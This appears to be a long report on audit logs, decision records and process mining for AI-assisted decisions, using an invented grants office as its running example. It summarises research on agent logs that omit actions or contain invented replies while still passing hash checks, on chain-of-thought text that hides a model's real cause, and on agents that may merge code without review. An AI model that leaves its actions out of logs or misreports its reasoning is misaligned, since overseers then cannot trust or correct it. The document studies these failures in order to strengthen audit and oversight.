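An office that writes its own records could also rewrite them after a complaint. The usual protection is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and changing even one character produces a different code. Each record includes the code of the record before it. If someone edits the reason in record 57, its code no longer matches the one stored in record 58. To hide the edit, they must also replace the stored code in record 58, which changes record 58's own code, and so on to the end of the chain.

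Someone who controls the whole log can rewrite the entire chain. The office can guard against this by regularly giving the latest code to an outsider, such as an auditor, because a rewritten chain would no longer match it. Even then, the chain reveals changes but does not stop anyone from deleting the log or entering false information in the first place. Wang and colleagues found little mention of tamper protection in the systems they surveyed, which leaves readers to trust whoever holds the record.

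Sealed records also conflict with the right under EU privacy law to have personal data erased. Solozobov suggests storing only the code of a personal document, or encrypting the document and destroying the key when the data must be erased. The code lets an auditor confirm that a file is the one the software used, but it cannot recover page 31 if the office has since deleted the application. Information that arrives later, such as a successful appeal, goes into a new record linked to the old one, so the chain stays intact.

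### Many logs and no common format

Much of the software industry records activity with OpenTelemetry, an open standard that describes a run as a trace made up of timed steps called spans. It includes conventions for generative AI. Engineers can see from a trace, for example, that a drafting step took nine seconds and called a model twice. Solozobov criticizes OpenTelemetry for recording what happened in a system but not the reasons for a decision or the alternatives that people considered.

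The US government's catalog of security controls (NIST SP 800-53) lists what an audit record should contain, and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, also prescribes record-keeping. Solozobov notes that neither supplies a data format. The EU's AI Act doesn't supply one either. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, those systems must record events automatically, and organizations must keep the logs for at least six months. An office could meet that duty with three separate logs that nobody can link.

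Joining provenance records is harder when several organizations are involved. If a vendor runs the ranking software, the office's graph may start at the ranked list, much as the lender in the SCHUFA case had a score but not the method behind it. Singh and colleagues suggest that organizations require access to each other's provenance records by contract. PROV allows each party to put its statements in a named "bundle" and to record who wrote it and when, so the office can keep both its own account and the vendor's without either replacing the other. To link the two accounts, both parties must use the same identifier for the same application, which the office can arrange without waiting for a standard.

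## What can a decision record prove?

Suppose the applicant whose larger award was on page 31 appeals, and the grants office gives a reviewer every record it has, correctly linked. The reviewer can trace the refusal back through the panel meeting, the edit and the draft to the application. She still has to find out whether the records include the grounds for the refusal and whether they are accurate. A good format helps get the grounds recorded, but the records' accuracy depends mostly on who wrote them.

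### Four uses and ten questions

Organizations usually keep the evidence for a decision and its outcome, but often lose the step between them. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, sets out what a record of that step must contain. A record is sufficient if what it states about the decision is true, and if a reader who has only the record and the items it cites can do four things:

- explain why the organization reached the outcome;
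- bound it, meaning work out what people may rely on it for;
- re-derive it, or see exactly why nobody can;
- challenge it.

Bounding is the least familiar of these. An officer at another funder who sees "refused" may conclude that the applicant handles money badly, although the panel did not decide that.

Brandes derives ten questions from the four uses. The answers in the table are for the page 31 refusal.

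| Question | Needed to | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did someone claim, and who? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | The AI draft recommended refusal |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | Explain, bound | Judging experience takes judgment |
| On what material did they decide? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | The edited assessment only |
| Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge | The panel |
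| Under which rule, and how did they apply it? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Untested applicants start with smaller grants |
| What is the outcome, where does it hold and for how long? | All four | Refused, in this round only |
| What does the outcome not establish? | Bound | That the applicant manages money badly |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | Bound, challenge | The applicant has never managed a larger award |
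| Can someone repeat the decision? | Re-derive | The rule, yes; the panel's judgment, no |
| Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | Challenge | Appeal to the head of grants over a factual error |

The eighth answer would probably have ended the dispute. An applicant who reads that the refusal depends on their never having managed a larger award can reply the same day, citing the page that shows they have.

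Brandes defends each of the ten questions by asking which use would fail without it. This is a reasonable argument for including all ten, but it doesn't prove that they are enough. Brandes also wrote them with his own existing record format in mind.

Routine events, in which nothing was unsettled, don't need such a record because an ordinary log is enough. Brandes treats a flag produced by a fixed rule as unsettled when people can reasonably dispute the choice of rule. By that standard the 800 unopened applications were not routine, even though the office refused everything ranked below 200, because an applicant could dispute the ranking criteria and the cut-off.

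### Valid, empty and false

Brandes separates four properties that people easily confuse. Conformance covers what a generic mechanical check can decide, such as whether every required field has an entry. Adequacy means the answers are specific enough for the four uses, which a reader has to judge. Fidelity means the record is true. Merits are about whether the decision was right. A sufficient record needs adequacy and fidelity, but the decision it describes can still be wrong.

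Brandes tested how far mechanical checks go using three synthetic records, about a disputed dataset label, an advertising campaign image and a change to a clinical trial's registration. He made 164 copies of these records, each with one defect. Validation against the format's schema rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section. It accepted the other 113, in which a field was empty, a detail specific to the subject was missing or two parts disagreed. It also accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were blank.

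Three further checks caught the other defects, but Brandes designed both the checks and the defects, so the counts don't estimate how often validation would work on real records. Better evidence comes from the example records he had distributed with the format, which passed all four checks even though they consisted largely of template text. One record applied a rule that depended on when a trial began enrolling patients but listed no evidence of that date.

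He also constructed two records to defeat the checks. One reported a split vote over a label as unanimous. It passed every check and read well, and only the voting platform's own log could have exposed it. The other truthfully described a system's mistake. The system had applied a rule about changes made after a trial started to a change made before the trial started. This record also passed, but a reader who reapplied the rule to the listed dates would find the error.

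A truthful record of the page 31 refusal would be like the second one, because it would cite the application, which the reviewer can open. In an office like this, a small falsehood is more likely, such as listing an application as material the panel considered when it was only attached to the agenda. The reviewer would then conclude that the panel saw page 31 and ignored it.

### What platforms write when they must give reasons

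Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires a hosting service that restricts someone's content or account to send that person "a clear and specific statement of reasons". The statement covers the facts, any use of automation, the rule applied, why the content falls under it, and how to seek redress. Online platforms also submit statements to a public database, which listed more than 4.7 billion in November 2026.

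Brandes compared the database's format with the ten questions. The format fully covers four: what material was used, who decided, under which rule, and with what outcome. It partly covers what someone claimed and what the outcome does not establish. It has no field for why the matter was unsettled, what the outcome depends on, whether anyone can repeat the decision, or how to challenge it. The missing challenge route matters less because the law requires that information in the statement sent to the user, though Brandes did not examine those statements.

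He then read 25 real statements from 25 platforms. All of them identified the decider and the outcome. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule, although the format has a field for that explanation. Under a stricter reading, 24 lacked one. One statement that did explain this concerned a browser extension removed for requesting two named permissions that it didn't use. Another platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the compulsory field for the facts, which would pass a check for blank fields. Only two statements touched on any of the four questions that the format leaves out.

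The sample is small, and 23 of the statements came from a single day. A language model graded them and Brandes checked the grades, without an independent human coder. He settled one grading rule only after reading 13 of the statements, so he reports results under both readings of the rule. No one has tested whether people with a sufficient record explain or challenge decisions better. The finding that platforms fill compulsory fields with generic text still looks fairly safe, because it holds under the lenient reading and went against his written expectation.

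### An intact log with an email missing

Fidelity requires something outside the record, which Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. Their example is a claim a company might make about its AI agent, "a person approves every external email". Before anyone can check the claim, the company and its auditor must settle the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes each of them, and a rule for reaching a verdict. The verdict can be that the records support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecidable.

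In their invented case, company policy requires a person to approve each email with an attachment in advance, through a permission that names the recipient and the file. The agent keeps its own log, an authorization server stores the permissions, and a mail gateway logs every email that leaves the company. For one email, someone clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the server has no permission for it. If the server's log is complete, that email alone contradicts the claim. For another email, the company has lost the server's log for the relevant hour. The right verdict on that email is "undecidable", because the lost log may have contained a permission.

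The auditor then checks the agent's own log. Its signature and hash chain both verify, but it lists three emails and the gateway shows four.

The seal on the log protects only the emails entered in it. Zhao and colleagues prove this by comparing two possible histories. In the first, the agent sent three approved emails. In the second, it also sent an unapproved email and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict on whether every email was approved. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the verdict must be "undecidable". A single unapproved email can disprove the claim, but supporting it takes a record that would have caught every unapproved email, written by someone the audited team does not control.

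Zhao and colleagues constructed this case and did not test their method on real audits. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on harnesses, the software that runs an AI agent and normally writes the record of what it did. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. They altered one harness so that it left out a model's reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in 14 others, and its hash chain still verified in all 28.

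Gaps also occur without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, failed to record some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one company's model, because it rejected certain replies and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records with an outside ledger and found that 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them SWE-agent's. The records themselves did not show which ones were misleading.

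Careful reading does not reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. When Dai and colleagues made one alteration in each of 115 records, an AI examiner flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Human readers, judged by majority verdict, did worse, flagging 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. In a separate test, checking records against an independent ledger of the traffic between harness and model exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. All the records came from coding tasks. The researchers had refined the alterations until a strong model could not spot them side by side with the originals, so readers would probably do better against cruder alterations.

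The grants office's letter system may already serve as an independent writer, if another team runs it. If the system sent 904 refusal letters in the example round and the office holds decision records for only 900 refusals, four applicants received a refusal that nobody documented. A refusal record with no matching letter identifies an applicant whom the office refused but never told. Neither comparison shows that anybody read a file. Zhao and colleagues likewise say that none of their records can show what an approver understood.

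### Can the model's reasoning be the reason?

Many AI models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An office could paste that text into the record as its grounds for the decision.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a model's written reasoning is not enough to explain its output. In one experiment they describe, researchers reordered the options in a prompt's example multiple-choice questions so that the right answer was always in the same position. Models then tended to pick that position even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed arguments for their choice that never mentioned the position. In another, researchers put a hint giving an answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Researchers also examined the internal workings of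 Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found that it partly used a kind of lookup table. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying digits.

All of these models are old, and Barez and colleagues report other researchers' caution that tests with planted hints can overstate the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also cites findings that stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. If so, a long calculation of an applicant's eligibility deserves more trust than a paragraph on why the applicant's management looks weak, because the model might have made that judgment without any written steps.

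Part of the difficulty is that "reason" can mean a cause or a justification. The panel may adopt the draft's argument as its own, as it might adopt a clerk's memo. Whether the argument holds then depends on the application and the funding rules, whatever happened inside the model. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) similarly suggests that AI systems should have to supply legally valid justifications, as human deciders do. But a sound justification doesn't rule out an unstated cause, such as the applicant's name. To check whether the name had an effect, the office would have to change it, run the draft again and compare the results, over many files.

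The timing of the reasons matters too. US courts judge a federal agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. Brandes traces this rule to a 1943 Supreme Court case, *SEC v. Chenery*. The Court restated it in 2020, saying that an agency may later elaborate on its original reasons but "may not provide new ones". An agency that refused an application without anyone opening it would therefore struggle to defend the refusal with an explanation that the model wrote months later, because nobody relied on that text at the time. The rule does not bind a private grants office, but the objection to a late explanation applies equally there.

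*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) accepts that an advanced model's reasons may exist only in internal activity that people cannot yet interpret. It proposes that US agencies instead keep a "Model and System Dossier" documenting each system's role, data, test results, monitoring, changes and responsible officials, as well as whether human reviewers actually use their discretion. Courts would then ask whether the agency had audited the system properly. The dossier could help a court judge whether a ranking tool works in general, but it would not show why one application came 640th. Unless the tests included scanned documents, a court could also approve the dossier while the software went on misreading scanned budgets.

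### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems, which include certain uses in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment. Article 12 requires automatic recording. Providers, the companies that supply the systems, must keep the logs that are under their control under Article 16, which refers to Article 19 (reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*). Article 26(6) places a similar duty on deployers, the organizations that use the systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

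None of these duties apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on July 27 postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

Six months is short for a dispute. A candidate rejected in January who learns in September that software screened her application may find that the employer has lawfully deleted the log. The phrase "under their control" also limits what an employer must keep, since one that uses a vendor's hosted tool may hold very few logs. Zhao and colleagues point out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim, so a company could comply with a log that cannot show whether a person approved anything.

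A separate provision, Article 86, gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. An organization that keeps its logs for the full six months could still be unable to give that explanation if no one recorded what the people involved did with the system's output.

### How record-keeping changes what people write

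A duty to keep records also affects the people who write them. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 100 professionals in 21 countries who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 58 said that record-keeping had changed their organization, and 50 of the 58 called the changes positive. According to 22% of respondents, employees had altered their behavior, in some cases only by documenting more carefully. But 23 said that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping.

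There is less evidence of outright falsification. Chappidi and colleagues say people may falsify records, delay entries or describe events favorably, but give no count of falsifications. One respondent reported that people had made "mass changes" to information to meet their performance targets, then reversed them after the audit. Respondents came from an online recruitment platform and described their own workplaces, so the 23 may include anything from forged entries to complaints about a form.

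A hash chain checked by an outsider would expose bulk edits of that kind, but it would not show that a panel member wrote "application read in full" without reading it. Offices that discipline staff over what their records reveal will probably get more false entries like this.

### AI use that nobody records

Staff can also leave their use of AI out of the record entirely. Monitoring office computers might catch a grants officer who pastes text into a chatbot, but not one who asks the chatbot on her own phone, and her record will pass every check. As with the missing email, the record is incomplete, but here there may be no gateway to compare it with.

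A declaration on the form ("Did you use AI?") helps less than it appears to. Suppose staff used an unapproved chatbot for 40 of 100 assessments but admitted it only a quarter of the time. The office would receive 10 declarations of use and 90 denials, and 30 of the denials, or one in three, would be false. Denials become more reliable if staff can admit to using AI without getting into trouble, or if the office provides an approved tool that logs its own use and is good enough that nobody wants to use an unapproved one.

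An office can estimate how common hidden use is while protecting the people who answer. In randomized response, each person privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" on heads regardless of the truth, and answers honestly on tails. If 130 of 200 staff say yes, about 100 of those answers come from the coin, so roughly 30 of the other 100 people used an unapproved tool. With this many staff, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 43%, and people have to trust the coin enough to answer honestly. The survey also cannot show which files were affected. If the estimate is 30%, the office has to treat "written by the officer" as an unverified claim in any particular record, including the one the reviewer of the page 31 refusal is holding.

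## What do event logs show about the path a decision took?

The reviewer of the page 31 refusal has the records of a single application. They don't show whether the grants office treats other applications the same way, for example whether officers usually edit the AI system's drafts before the panel meets. To find out, she would have to compare many cases. Process mining is a set of techniques for doing this with the time-stamped entries that office software already stores. Analysts use it to find the routes that hundreds or thousands of cases took, whereas a PROV graph traces one result back to its sources.

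### From rows to a map

An event log is a table with one row per event. *IBM Multilevel Process Mining vs De Facto Object-Centric Process Mining Approaches* (Ronzoni, Antony and colleagues, 2025) lists three fields that every row needs: a case identifier, an activity and a time. The case is the thing that staff are handling, such as an insurance claim, and the activity is the step they took. A fourth field, the resource, names the person or system that took the step. This field is optional, so a log that is good enough for finding delays may not show who made a decision.

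In an invented log from the grants office, application 5 has these rows:

| Case | Activity | Time | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Rank | March 3, 09:00 | AI system |
| 5 | Draft | March 3, 09:20 | AI system |
| 5 | Decide | March 10, 14:05 | Panel |
| 5 | Edit | March 10, 16:30 | Ana |
| 5 | Send letter | March 12, 10:00 | Cleo |

Many process-mining tools can read such a log if the office stores it in XES (eXtensible Event Stream), a standard format.

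The official procedure for shortlisted applications has five steps in a fixed order: rank, draft, edit, decide, send letter. The log covers five applications. Applications 1, 2 and 3 followed the procedure, with Ana editing the drafts for 1 and 3 and Ben editing the draft for 2. Application 4 went from draft to decision without an edit, and application 5 took the route shown in the table.

An analyst can turn the log into a directly-follows graph by drawing a box for each activity and an arrow wherever one activity comes straight after another in the same case. Each arrow carries a count:

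| From | To | Applications | In the official procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | Draft | 5 | Yes |
| Draft | Edit | 3 | Yes |
| Edit | Decide | 3 | Yes |
| Decide | Send letter | 4 | Yes |
| Draft | Decide | 2 | No |
| Decide | Edit | 1 | No |
| Edit | Send letter | 1 | No |

Conformance checking compares each case with the procedure and lists the steps that are missing, added or out of order. Application 4 has no edit. Application 5 has no edit before the decision and an extra one afterwards. Ana may have made the later edit so that the file would look complete, or because the panel asked her to write down its reasons, and the log is consistent with both explanations.

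Each arrow in the graph summarizes several cases, so a reader can follow the arrows along a route that no application took. The arrows lead from "draft" to "decide" to "edit" and back to "decide", as if the panel had considered an application twice.

*Object-centric process management* (Seidel, Weske and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes prescriptive models, which define how work should go, from descriptive models, which represent work that has happened. The procedure is prescriptive and the graph is descriptive, and a mismatch between them doesn't show which needs to change. Skipping the edit may be harmless if officers skip it only for drafts they have checked. *From Event Logs to Governed Action* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that a model mined from a log can describe the past without justifying any particular action.

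### Who passes cases to whom

The resource field makes it possible to follow the people and systems as well as the steps. van der Aalst, Reijers and Song, in *Discovering Social Networks from Event Logs*, define a measure called handover of work. In its simplest form, it counts how often an event by one performer comes directly before an event by another in the same case. The five applications give this table, where each row shows who passed work on and each column who received it:

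| From | AI system | Ana | Ben | Panel | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Panel | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The software passed two of the five applications straight to the panel. To make logs of different sizes comparable, van der Aalst and colleagues divide each count by the number of direct successions in the whole log. This log has 19, so the link from the software to the panel has a weight of 2/19, or about 0.11.

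Ana's link to the panel has the same weight as the software's, which understates the software's influence because it wrote every draft she edited. Another version of the measure also counts indirect handovers, reducing them by a chosen factor for each intermediate step. With a factor of one half, a draft that reaches the panel through Ana's edit counts as 0.5. Before division, the software's total for the panel, which covers both ranking and drafting, rises from 2 to 5.25, while Ana's stays at 2. An office that wants to know how far its software's influence extends should use the indirect version, even though the factor is arbitrary.

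Two events can also appear next to each other in a log by coincidence. In a hospital log, a blood sample may come just before a patient's death without having caused it. Van der Aalst and colleagues offer a stricter version that counts a handover only if one step depends on the other in a model of the process.

Their measure of subcontracting counts how often one performer acts between two steps by another. If an officer starts an assessment, has a tool summarize the budget and then finishes the assessment herself, the measure would count this as subcontracting to the tool. This pattern is weak evidence that she kept control of the case, since it came back to her before moving on.

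van der Aalst and colleagues tried their measures on about 5,000 cases, mostly a matter of handling invoices, at a Dutch public works department with about 1,000 civil servants. With more than 33,000 events, nobody could have drawn up the table by hand.

### One signature, 800 refusals

In the five-application log, each event belongs to one case. That doesn't work for the 800 applications that nobody opened, because one person refused them all by signing one list. If each application is a case, the office has to copy the signature into 800 cases, and a count of human decisions will include that one signature 800 times. Ronzoni and colleagues call this convergence. Their example is a payment that covers several invoices and appears once for each, so the company seems to have received more payments than it did.

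Treating the funding round as the case avoids the copies but creates a different problem, called divergence. All the edits and decisions form one long sequence that doesn't show which edit belonged to which decision. If Ben edits application 2 just after the panel decides application 1, his edit looks like the late edit in application 5. Seidel and colleagues warn in their manifesto that, with traditional logs, the choice of case can significantly affect what an analyst concludes.

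In an object-centric log, one event can refer to any number of objects of different types, such as an application, a list and a meeting. *OCEL (Object-Centric Event Log) 2.0 Specification* (Berti, Koren and colleagues, 2024) defines the format that many object-centric logging tools use. Unlike the 2020 version, it can also record changes to an object, relations between objects, and a label on each relation, called a qualifier. The grants office could log one signing event linked to one list, and link the list to its 800 applications. The log would then show one signature and still identify the applications it covered. A qualifier could also distinguish the files a panel member opened from those that someone only attached to the agenda.

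The office still has to choose whether to link the signing event to each application directly or only through the list. *Towards a Simple and Extensible Standard for Object-Centric Event Data (OCED)* (2024) reports that analysts mostly use links between objects for filtering and searching, and links between events and objects for drawing process maps and checking conformance. If the office links the signing event only to the list, a tool could leave the signature out when it draws the path of an unopened application.

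IBM's product instead builds each case from several linked objects and counts a shared event once. Ronzoni and colleagues, writing about their own company's software, acknowledge that if one of two orders in a case breaks the procedure, the tool flags both.

### Two searches of the same insurance claims

The insurer If P&C has about 4 million customers in the Nordic and Baltic countries. Its claim handlers look for certain "claim parts" that need special treatment, though the company keeps their nature confidential. A handler who spots one reports it, and a specialist may then open an investigation.

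*AI-Enhanced Business Process Automation* (Khayatbashi, Sjölind and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened when the company, If, added an AI system to this work. Three of the four researchers were affiliated with If. In September 2024, the company began using OpenAI's GPT-4o in one of its 77 lines of business to read claim descriptions and handlers' notes and pass leads to the investigators. Handlers kept working as before, so for five months they and the software searched the same claims.

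| | Number |
|---|---|
| Claims registered | 3,743 |
| Claim parts flagged by handlers | 68 |
| Claim parts flagged by the AI system | 1,034 |
| Investigations opened | 26 |
| – flagged by both | 18 |
| – flagged by the AI system alone | 5 |
| – flagged by handlers alone | 3 |

The AI system flagged about 15 times as many claim parts as the handlers did. Experts at the company thought the handlers' rate, 1.8% of claims, was too low, and the AI system's rate, 27.6%, was about what they expected.

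That doesn't establish how many of the 1,034 flags were right. The company had estimated that its handlers found 70% of claim parts. If that estimate was right, their 68 reports suggest that there were only about 97 parts to find, so more than 900 of the software's flags were false. If 800 of the flags were right, the handlers found fewer than one in ten parts.

The company's pre-launch test doesn't settle the matter because it used a balanced set of labeled claims. The best version of the model found 81% of the claim parts in that set, and 81% of its flags were correct. If "balanced" means that half the test claims contained a claim part, the model wrongly flagged about one in five of the others. At that rate, it would produce roughly 700 false flags among 3,743 claims even if claim parts were rare.

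Investigators opened 26 investigations, and the company concluded that it had too few investigators to follow up the leads. The bottleneck had moved from finding claim parts to investigating them. Investigators had always picked cases by their own business criteria. They opened investigations for 21 of the 68 claim parts that handlers reported (31%), but for only five of the at least 966 flags that came from the software alone (about 0.5%). The AI system greatly expanded the list of possible investigations, but people still largely determined which ones took place. Hiring more investigators to work through the software's list could change that.

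An AI flag on an investigated claim doesn't prove that the flag prompted the investigation. In the table, 23 of the 26 investigations have a matching AI flag, but Khayatbashi and colleagues found that investigators had opened some of them before the AI system scanned the claim. In those cases, a handler had reported the claim part, an investigator had acted on the report, and the software flagged the claim later.

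Comparing the times would remove these cases. But an investigation that started after a flag may not have been prompted by it, because the investigator may have been working from the handler's report and never seen the flag. Even the five investigations that only the software had flagged may have started because an investigator noticed something herself. Logging when an investigator opens an AI lead could help narrow this down.

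The study used OCEL 2.0, which let the researchers answer new questions without extracting the data again. However, the format could not show that a note had expired, so the researchers kept only the latest note written before the AI scan. The log may lack the note that a handler relied on when she reported a claim part.

Managers could not make sense of the object-centric maps, even after the researchers reduced the number of object types, so the researchers flattened the log back to one case per claim and presented ordinary directly-follows graphs. In one graph, a few claims had repeated predictions because messages had timed out in a queue and the system had recorded the same prediction more than once. A reader would have to know the software well to avoid mistaking these duplicates for new predictions by the AI system.

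### Logging a whole team of agents

At If, an AI system took over one step in a process that people ran. AI agents can also run an entire process. When they do, details such as which model an agent called matter, but ordinary logs have no fields for them. Engineers' monitoring tools record these details, but in a form that process-mining software cannot readily use.

In *Agent Behavior Mining* (2026), Vu, Körner and colleagues, who all work at the software company SAP, propose an event model that treats each conversation with a user as one case. It has six types of event: a user's prompt, an agent starting work, an agent finishing, a call to a language model, the use of a tool, and a transfer to another agent. An event can also include the agent's name, the language model used, the cost, the instructions passed to a tool, and any reasoning text the model produced. The events are recorded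 in the XES log format, so existing tools can read them.

The researchers tested the model on a simulated coffee shop where four agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, took orders, managed stock, made drinks and handled refunds. In a workshop, 18 practitioners, mainly consultants, architects and managers, spent an hour interacting with the agents and generated 371 cases. These included failures that the researchers had induced, such as invented information and repeated loops.

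The resulting map showed that the order agent handed work to the stock agent 191 times and to the refunds agent 66 times. Conformance checking showed that the order agent sometimes skipped calculating the total. The barista agent skipped estimating the preparation time and then remade an item at a point where the specification did not allow it. In one group of similar orders, it made the estimate first in 13 cases and skipped it in four. A manager who saw only the finished orders would have had no reason to suspect any of this.

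Vu and colleagues give examples of what the checks found but don't report what share of the induced failures the checks caught. Conformance checking detects only departures from a specified sequence, so an agent that follows every step and then grants an undeserved refund will pass.

After half an hour with the dashboards, 15 of the 18 participants (83%) reported at least a moderate improvement in transparency, and 13 (72%) rated the insights helpful or very helpful. When asked which insight was most valuable, 78% chose the comparison of different routes through the process.

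These ratings measure perceived usefulness. Participants made no real decisions about the agents, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone judged the agents' work more accurately with the dashboards. The workshop also opened with a half-hour briefing on the risks the tool is supposed to address, which may have made people more receptive to it. Researchers could test whether the dashboards improve oversight by comparing how well participants find failures the researchers already know about, with and without the dashboards. The coffee shop log, with its induced failures, would suit such a test well.

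One participant, an enterprise architect, wanted the tool to write a paragraph explaining why the agents reached a result. That would help managers who can't read process maps, a problem at If, but it would also put another AI summary between them and the evidence.

Choosing what counts as a case is still difficult with agents. If a customer orders a coffee and then complains about last week's bill in the same conversation, the model records two separate matters as one case.

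### Whose login was it?

All of these methods depend on the resource field being right. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes a common workaround in which a company lets an agent use a person's login or a service account, which is an account for software. If the agent uses a person's login, later logs can't distinguish its actions from the person's. If several programs share a service account, the log shows that software acted but not which program.

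Suppose the grants office's drafting tool runs under Ana's login. For the same five applications, the table now shows Ana passing four to the panel and Ben passing one. It no longer shows that two went straight from the software to the panel, so every application seems to have gone through a human officer. The directly-follows graph still shows that two drafts were not edited, but a manager would assume that Ana had written them and saw no need to edit her own work.

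*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes giving each agent a credential that identifies both the agent and the person who authorized it. The log can then record both, much like the delegation link in PROV. This works only for agents that the organization has set up itself, not for chatbots that staff use privately.

Misattribution can also run in the other direction, when an automated account carries out a decision that a person made. Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, reconstructed the histories of 29,585 pull requests involving five AI coding tools, nearly all from 2025. With three of the tools (Cursor, Devin and Copilot), agents started at least 96% of the pull requests, but automated accounts merged only 54 pull requests across all five.

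In 33 of those 54, a person had completed a review before the automated account merged the change, so the software only carried out the last step. The other 21 have no recorded review. A team may have set a rule to merge any change that passed its tests, in which case people made the decision in advance, or an agent may have acted on its own. The log looks the same either way because it shows who executed the merge but not who decided on it. It also doesn't show whether a review was a 30-second approval or a thorough one.

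Chung and Hassan treat the 21 as an upper limit on merges that agents decided alone. That holds only if agents never merged under a developer's login, which they could not tell from their data. They identified automated accounts by GitHub's own label or by words such as "bot" and "claude" in the account name, so an agent working under a developer's login would count as a person. A developer with the login "abbott" could also count as software, though they found such errors in only 0.36% of the events they could check. For the tools from OpenAI and Anthropic, people appear to have started at least 95.6% of the pull requests, but some of that figure may reflect whose account the tool used to save its first change.

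### Steps that leave no trace

Someone may have edited an application even if the log shows no edit. An officer might have marked up a printout or emailed her changes to the panel's secretary. Van der Aalst and colleagues note that events go missing when people do a step by hand or when another organization's system handles it. Conformance checking does not distinguish these cases from a step that nobody took, so the grants office should ask the people who handled application 4 before criticizing anyone over it.

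Gaps in logs also follow patterns. Yang and colleagues describe logs as partial traces shaped by software settings, incentives, workarounds and missing paperwork. A team under pressure may log fewer steps because it is cutting corners or because it enters the data after doing the work, and its log will look poor either way. Workers also adapt once managers start acting on the logs, so later logs will not describe the same behavior.

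A route's absence from a log is weak evidence that the route can't occur. Van der Aalst and colleagues point out that ten activities that can happen in any order allow more than 3.6 million sequences, far more than most logs could contain. If no application in a year's log went from the software to the applicant without a person in between, the office still needs to check whether its settings would allow that route.

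### Monitoring the software means monitoring the staff

A log that shows how often an employee edits drafts can also show how quickly she works and how long she was away from her desk. Van der Aalst and colleagues recognized that event logs could be used to measure employees' performance systematically. They advised that when entries can be traced to individuals, those employees should know that the organization is logging their actions and monitoring them. Their software could replace workers' names with random ones before the analysis.

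Replacing staff names with random ones offers little protection in a small office, where everyone knows that only Cleo sends the letters. Finding out who holds real authority rarely requires names, though. The grants office could record roles instead and still see that the AI system passed three applications to an officer and two straight to the panel. It would need names only to follow up a particular case, and could keep them in a separate, restricted file. Dropping the resource field altogether would protect staff but lose the distinction between people and software.

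Employers could also use the same records to build AI agents, which workers might like even less. *Using Process Mining to Generate AI Agents from Software Engineering Process Records* (2026) describes a method for turning records of past work into agents tailored to a project. The researchers applied it to more than 21,000 events from eight years of development on Commitizen, an open-source software project, and asked ten people to judge how well the resulting agents matched their expectations. The agents were meant to work alongside people, but an employer could try the same method on the logs it keeps to check that people are still in charge. An office that wants honest entries in those logs could commit in writing to using them only to oversee decisions, not to rate or replace the staff who make them.

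## What share of consequential decisions originates with AI?

An office that can trace the route each case took can count how many cases took each route. Kulveit and colleagues wanted researchers to do something similar on a large scale by tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. Such a measure is an origin share, the fraction of a stated set of decisions whose content an AI system produced first.

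Anyone who calculates an origin share has to make four choices:

- which decisions to count;
- what makes a decision originate with AI;
- how much weight to give each decision;
- who classifies them.

People who choose differently can get very different figures for the same office without anyone making a mistake.

### Five figures for one grants office

At least five percentages correctly describe the original grants round, in which the panel saw 200 of the 1,000 applications and funded 100:

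| Figure | What it counts | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Outcomes that a person signed (1,000 of 1,000) | Who holds formal authority? |
| 80% | Refusals that nobody read (800 of 1,000) | How often did no person consider the case? |
| 99% | Outcomes that match the AI system's output (990 of 1,000) | How often do the office and the software agree? |
| 5% | Drafts that the panel reversed (10 of 200) | How often does the panel depart from the advice it sees? |
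| 100% | Grants that began as AI recommendations (100 of 100) | Did anyone win a grant without the software's support? |

The first and last figures are both 100%, yet one suggests that people are in charge and the other that the software is.

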